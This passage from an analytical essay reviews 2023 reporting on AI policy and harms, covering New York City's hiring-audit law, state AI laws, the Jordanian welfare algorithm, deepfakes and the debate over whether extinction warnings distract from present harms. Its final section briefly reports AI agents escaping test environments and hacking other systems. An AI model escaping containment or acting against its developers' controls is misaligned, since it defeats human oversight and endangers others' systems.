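Ryan-Mosley was therefore wrong to write that the audits would make employers "prove that their systems are not racist or sexist". The law requires employers to have their systems measured and to publish the results, but those results can be bad. Ryan-Mosley's later description of the ratio was accurate, as was the point that auditors need not find out how the algorithm reaches its decisions. The essay also opens with evidence that hiring tools favour candidates who are white, male and able-bodied, without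 noting that the required audits cover only sex, race and ethnicity. A tool could reject every disabled applicant, and the published ratios might still look fine.

### Has anyone enforced it?

Within months, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the published audits. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about the tools, according to "Null Compliance" (2024) by Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues. Ryan-Mosley had quoted the head of the federal employment commission as saying that as many as four in five companies use automation in employment decisions. If that was even roughly true of these employers, very few of those using automation were publishing anything. The figures don't prove that the rest broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and an outsider can't tell an exempt company from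 one that is ignoring the rules.

The state's auditors had better access. The New York State Comptroller examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Nobody had ruled on those 17 cases, but differences of interpretation are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

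DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's reviews. According to a summary of the audit on the local blog 100percentbronx (2025), the city also had trouble spotting violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Candidates in that position often don't know that software screened them and so have no reason to complain, which leaves the law dependent on employers to reveal that it applies to them.

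Cahn had told Ryan-Mosley that "I don't think a single company is going to be held accountable" because of the law. His prediction was nearly right for the first two years. Ryan-Mosley had featured it prominently in her essay, alongside supporters' view that the law was a good but imperfect start, so the audit would not have surprised her readers.

### Washington and the states

Ryan-Mosley's main essay on federal policy that spring was "An early guide to policymaking on generative AI" (27 March 2023). Ryan-Mosley wrote it in response to a policy professor in Washington who had asked what lawmakers should make of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. Ryan-Mosley thought it would take months, if not years, to understand the policy implications. That was a sensible thing to tell readers who wanted a quick answer, and Congress has still not passed a general AI law.

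President Biden acted on AI by executive order, without Congress. On 30 October 2023, Ryan-Mosley and Melissa Heikkilä, the magazine's AI reporter, published "Three things to know about the White House's executive order on AI". The order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government and directed officials to develop standards for labelling AI-generated content. Ryan-Mosley and Heikkilä welcomed the emphasis on transparency but found little detail on enforcement. They also warned that a future president could overturn the order at any time, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

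Ryan-Mosley made their boldest forecast about American law at the end of the Local Law 144 essay. They expected "local laws that take on one particular application of the technology" while the country waited for federal legislation. They were right about the wait, but more of the laws came from states than from cities. Some did address a single application. Since January 2026, for example, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and has required them to tell workers when they use it. The Massachusetts face recognition bill, which Ryan-Mosley covered the same month as the essay was published, also targeted a single application, but it failed.

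The most ambitious state laws reach beyond a single use of AI. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that covers hiring, lending, housing, health care and other important decisions, and then postponed it. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires companies that develop the most powerful models to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, whatever the models are used for. New York State enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. Ryan-Mosley didn't foresee that states would regulate the models themselves, though in July 2023 it was reasonable to expect more laws like New York City's.

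They also treated local laws as something to tolerate until Congress acted, and did not consider that the federal government might try to block them first. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision by a vote of 99 to 1. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration needs a judge or Congress to agree.

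## Which AI risks did the reporting put first, and does that ordering hold up?

Ryan-Mosley put the harm that AI systems already do ahead of existential risk. They argued this most directly in the 9 June 2023 issue of The Technocrat, ten days after the one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI. The issue drew on the RightsCon conference in Costa Rica, which Ryan-Mosley followed online.

### The argument from RightsCon

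Ryan-Mosley (2023), in *It's time to talk about the real AI risks*, started by contrasting the news with RightsCon. In the news, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were calling for urgent action against existential risk. People at RightsCon talked about AI just as much but worried about different things.

Several speakers blamed the rush to release chatbots on companies' pursuit of profit. Gideon Lichfield, the editor of Wired and a former editor of MIT Technology Review, argued that everyone was "jumping into the void holding our noses" because Google and Microsoft were trying to beat each other. Kent Walker of Google replied by citing social benefits, such as drug discovery, and restated the company's commitment to human rights. That doesn't really answer Lichfield, since a company can still release a useful product too early to keep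 up with a rival.

The next day the AI researcher Timnit Gebru criticised the extinction warnings. "Ascribing agency to a tool is a mistake," she said, and a diversion tactic by people who had put billions of dollars into AI companies. She also mocked Hinton for comparing GPT-4 to a butterfly a few months before calling it an existential risk. Frederike Kaltheuner, who led technology work at Human Rights Watch, wanted to start with known risks. She asked "Whose extinction?" because AI was already harming marginalised people.

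Ryan-Mosley then listed, in their own voice, three "clear, well-documented harms". One was misinformation from recommendation algorithms that favour extreme posts and chatbots that make things up. Another was bias, as in software that scores people for welfare fraud or in face recognition that makes more mistakes with darker-skinned women. The last was the loss of privacy when companies train models on personal data from the web and disclose little about it.

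All three problems were real in 2023, but the list doesn't support the headline, which implies that the other risks are not real. Evidence of bias in welfare software has no bearing on whether a much more capable system could escape human control. The issue also includes no reply from anyone worried about extinction, because Walker was there to defend Google. Ryan-Mosley attributed the warnings to "big Silicon Valley voices", which doesn't fit Bengio, a professor in Montreal.

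Kaltheuner's most specific worry was that companies would offer chatbots for risky purposes such as mental health therapy. That prediction has held up well. In August 2025, Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy.

### The welfare algorithm in Jordan

On 13 June 2023, in "An algorithm intended to reduce poverty might disqualify people in need", Ryan-Mosley reported in detail on the Jordanian welfare algorithm, which was also the last item in that week's newsletter. The algorithm helps distribute Takaful, a World Bank-funded benefit that pays poor families between 40 and 136 dinars ($56 to $192) a month. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) describes how the National Aid Fund, the government agency in charge, chooses which families receive it.

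A family fills in a questionnaire about its income and expenses, and the agency adds records from 37 government bodies, such as car registrations and business licences. The agency first removes families that fail basic tests, such as having an income below the official poverty line. An algorithm then uses 57 weighted indicators to estimate the income and wealth of the remaining families and ranks them. The agency pays the poorest families first until its fixed budget runs out, so a family that moves up the ranking into the paid group takes another family's place.

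The mistakes come from the indicators, which are sometimes poor proxies for wealth. Owning a car less than five years old automatically disqualifies a family, and an older car counts against it. Mariam, from one of Jordan's poorest villages, blamed the car when her family lost the benefit in 2022. They used it to carry water and sometimes couldn't afford the diesel. The algorithm may also treat high electricity use as a sign of financial comfort. But a 2020 survey cited by CHRGJ (2024), a human rights centre at New York University, found that almost 75% of low- to middle-income households in Jordan lived in badly insulated apartments, which take more power to heat and cool.

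The formula's rules undercount some families because they include only the Jordanian members of a household. Jordanian women, unlike Jordanian men, cannot pass on citizenship to a foreign spouse or their children, so a Jordanian woman supporting a foreign husband and three children without citizenship counts as a household of one.

Human Rights Watch conducted 70 interviews, 36 of them with individuals or families who had applied for Takaful. The interviews show how the rules hurt particular people, but not how often the algorithm misclassifies a family. Outsiders can't easily calculate that error rate because the agency refuses to publish the full list of indicators and their weights. The World Bank replied that Takaful was among the most redistributive and cost-effective poverty programmes in Jordan. That could well be true even if the programme still turns away many poor families.

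A paper form with the same 57 questions would have many of the same faults as the algorithm. Takaful reached 120,000 households in 2022, a small fraction of those below the poverty line, so any selection method would have left most of them out. Human Rights Watch mainly objects to rationing benefits by estimated poverty at all. It wants universal payments for children, disabled people and older people, citing an estimate that a modest package would cost less than 1% of GDP in its first year.

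The case is still good support for Ryan-Mosley's ordering, because it involves identifiable people, a known mechanism and an agency that could change the rules immediately. It also shows that software far less capable than a chatbot can do serious harm.

### Propaganda, junk websites and deepfakes

Misinformation came first on the RightsCon list, and Ryan-Mosley kept returning to it. "How generative AI is boosting the spread of disinformation and propaganda" (4 October 2023) covered an annual survey of internet freedom in 70 countries by Freedom House, an American democracy group. Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson (2023) found in *The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence* that people had used generative AI in at least 16 of those countries to sow doubt, smear opponents or influence public debate. They shared Ryan-Mosley's priorities, writing that existential risks "should not be allowed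 to overshadow" what AI was already doing to internet freedom.

The figure of 16 is the number of countries where this happened, whether or not it changed anyone's mind. The survey also ended in May 2023, only six months after ChatGPT's release. Funk and colleagues found a much larger human effort that already worked well without generative AI: at least 47 governments used paid or loyal commentators to manipulate online discussion, double the number a decade earlier.

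Ryan-Mosley's story about junk websites made a narrower claim and had better evidence. MIT Technology Review's *Junk websites filled with AI-generated text are pulling in money* (2023), published on 26 June, used findings shared exclusively with the magazine by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of websites. A chatbot can write the sites' articles for almost nothing, and the sites make money from programmatic advertising, in which software auctions the space on a page as it loads. Advertisers usually bid for a type of reader and don't choose each site, so a site can make money from inaccurate articles as long as people visit it.

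The NewsGuard report *Funding the Next Generation of Content Farms* (Brewster, Fishman and Xu, 2023) identified 141 major brands whose ads appeared on such sites, probably without the brands' knowledge. Google had served 90% of those ads. The article correctly warned that the problem was growing fast. According to The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information*, NewsGuard and Pangram Labs, which makes AI-detection software, have since found more than 3,000 of these sites. The number had doubled within a year and was rising by 300 to 500 a month. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells its ratings to advertisers, and a count of websites doesn't measure how many people read them.

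Ryan-Mosley's next deepfake story, "A high school's deepfake porn scandal is pushing US lawmakers into action" (1 December 2023), was about Francesca Mani, a 14-year-old at a New Jersey school, and had nothing to do with advertising or propaganda. Mani (2024) later told the Senate commerce committee, in *Testimony of Ms. Francesca Mani*, that a few classmates had made AI nude images of her and other girls without their consent.

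The headline was right about the lawmakers. The hearing was about the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish such images without consent, whether they are real or AI-made, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Mani was among the teenagers who had campaigned for it. Labelling an image as AI-made would not have helped her much, because these pictures humiliate their subject even when viewers know they are fake.

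### Did AI swing the elections?

Before the 2024 American election, many people expected deepfakes to harm politics as they had harmed Mani's school. Six weeks before the vote, more than half of Americans were extremely or very concerned that people would use AI to spread misleading information, according to Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in a database of AI use in that year's elections worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases, including one in which a candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice. For each of the other 39, they estimated that a similar fake would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. They also cited a count by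 the News Literacy Project, an American education group, in which "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut video, were seven times as common as AI content in the American election.

The best-known American case was a phone call in January 2024 that imitated President Biden's voice and urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, a street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a human impersonator could have recorded the same message. PolitiFact also quotes security technologist Bruce Schneier as saying that AI did not drive two of the biggest falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief.

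Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) explains why better fakes might not matter much. Changing votes is hard by any method. In one experiment, a campaign showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months and had very little effect. False stories mostly reach people who already agree with them and don't need a convincing video.

The evidence for this calmer view has gaps too. Brookings thinks there is too little data to draw firm conclusions about 2024 and objects to the confident claim that AI didn't matter. The database contains only the fakes that somebody noticed, and the most convincing ones are the most likely to be missing. A researcher quoted by PolitiFact thought deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties, an effect that a study of votes would not detect.

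Fear of political deepfakes returned before the 2026 midterms. In April, The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) described a wave of fake political content and weak laws against it. Most of the state laws it discusses only require political actors to disclose their use of AI. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told the magazine that lawmakers would end up "addressing yesterday's problems". The article is good evidence that such content had become common, but it came out almost seven months before the vote, so it couldn't measure any effect on the result.

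None of this refutes the misinformation item in the RightsCon issue, which was about recommendation algorithms and chatbot errors. But the fear that deepfakes would decide an election was speculation about the future, like the extinction warnings, and many people who rejected those warnings as speculative took the deepfake fear seriously. Simon and Altay also make a distraction argument, but about elections. They think that worrying about AI draws attention away from older threats to democracy, such as keeping people from voting.

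### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites Ryan-Mosley's RightsCon issue as one source of what it calls the Distraction Argument. In the paper's reconstruction, talk of extinction attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet, so present harms get less attention than they should.

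They found little evidence for any of these steps. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment. The people who signed the extinction statement included academics, politicians and others with no obvious stake in an AI company. In 2024 Governor Newsom of California vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models but signed several about deepfakes. He did sign a bill about catastrophic risks, SB 53, in 2025. But Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which covers sexual deepfakes, that same year, so concern about catastrophe hadn't crowded out concern about deepfakes.

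Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the open letter calling for a pause, so this is not a neutral source. Swoboda and colleagues concede there could be some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

Gebru's charge of self-interest fits Altman, whose company was raising billions, though a self-interested warning can still be correct. The charge doesn't fit Bengio, and it fits Hinton badly, since he had just left Google to speak freely. Hinton admired GPT-4 before he feared it, but that isn't suspicious, because someone impressed by what a system can do has more reason to worry about it.

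The philosophical paper *Big bang, low bar* argues against setting existential risk aside as hypothetical, on the principle that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. In one survey, machine learning researchers gave a median 5% chance of an outcome such as human extinction if AI reached human-level intelligence. Few people would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. Kaltheuner could fairly reply that the families Takaful rejected are not hypothetical. The argument's weak point is the 5% figure, which comes from researchers' guesses rather than measurement, but doubt about the figure doesn't justify treating the risk as zero.

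Researchers can test whether the warnings distract people. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

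The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms did not fall consistently, and in the first experiment it rose by 0.18 points on the same measure. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

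In the second experiment, however, people who read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and the drop did not appear in the larger third experiment.

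The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in taking the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments tested what individuals thought just after reading five headlines, but many critics are more concerned with who gets invited to Downing Street and which research gets money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also says that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

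### Is AI still only a tool?

Later developments have tested Gebru's remark about agency more than her remark about motives. In June 2023 "tool" was a reasonable word for a chatbot, which responded to a typed request with text and then stopped. Companies now sell AI agents, systems that take a goal, work out the steps, run software and adjust to the results. In 2026 AI developers disclosed cases of agents getting out of test environments and hacking other systems.

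Gebru was right about responsibility, because people at these companies built the agents, chose what they could reach and decided how closely to watch them. A headline about an AI that "escaped" can obscure those decisions, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns that organisations may hide human choices by overstating how independent their systems are. The incidents don't require us to believe that an agent has a mind or wants anything.

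The word "tool" is now a misleading guide to what such a system might do, though, because an agent can take steps that nobody asked for and that its developer was trying to prevent. People worried about existential risk had predicted this behaviour. The incidents are far less serious than extinction and don't show that it is coming. But they have already happened, so they count as present harms, and they aren't misinformation, bias or a loss of privacy in the sense Ryan-Mosley meant.
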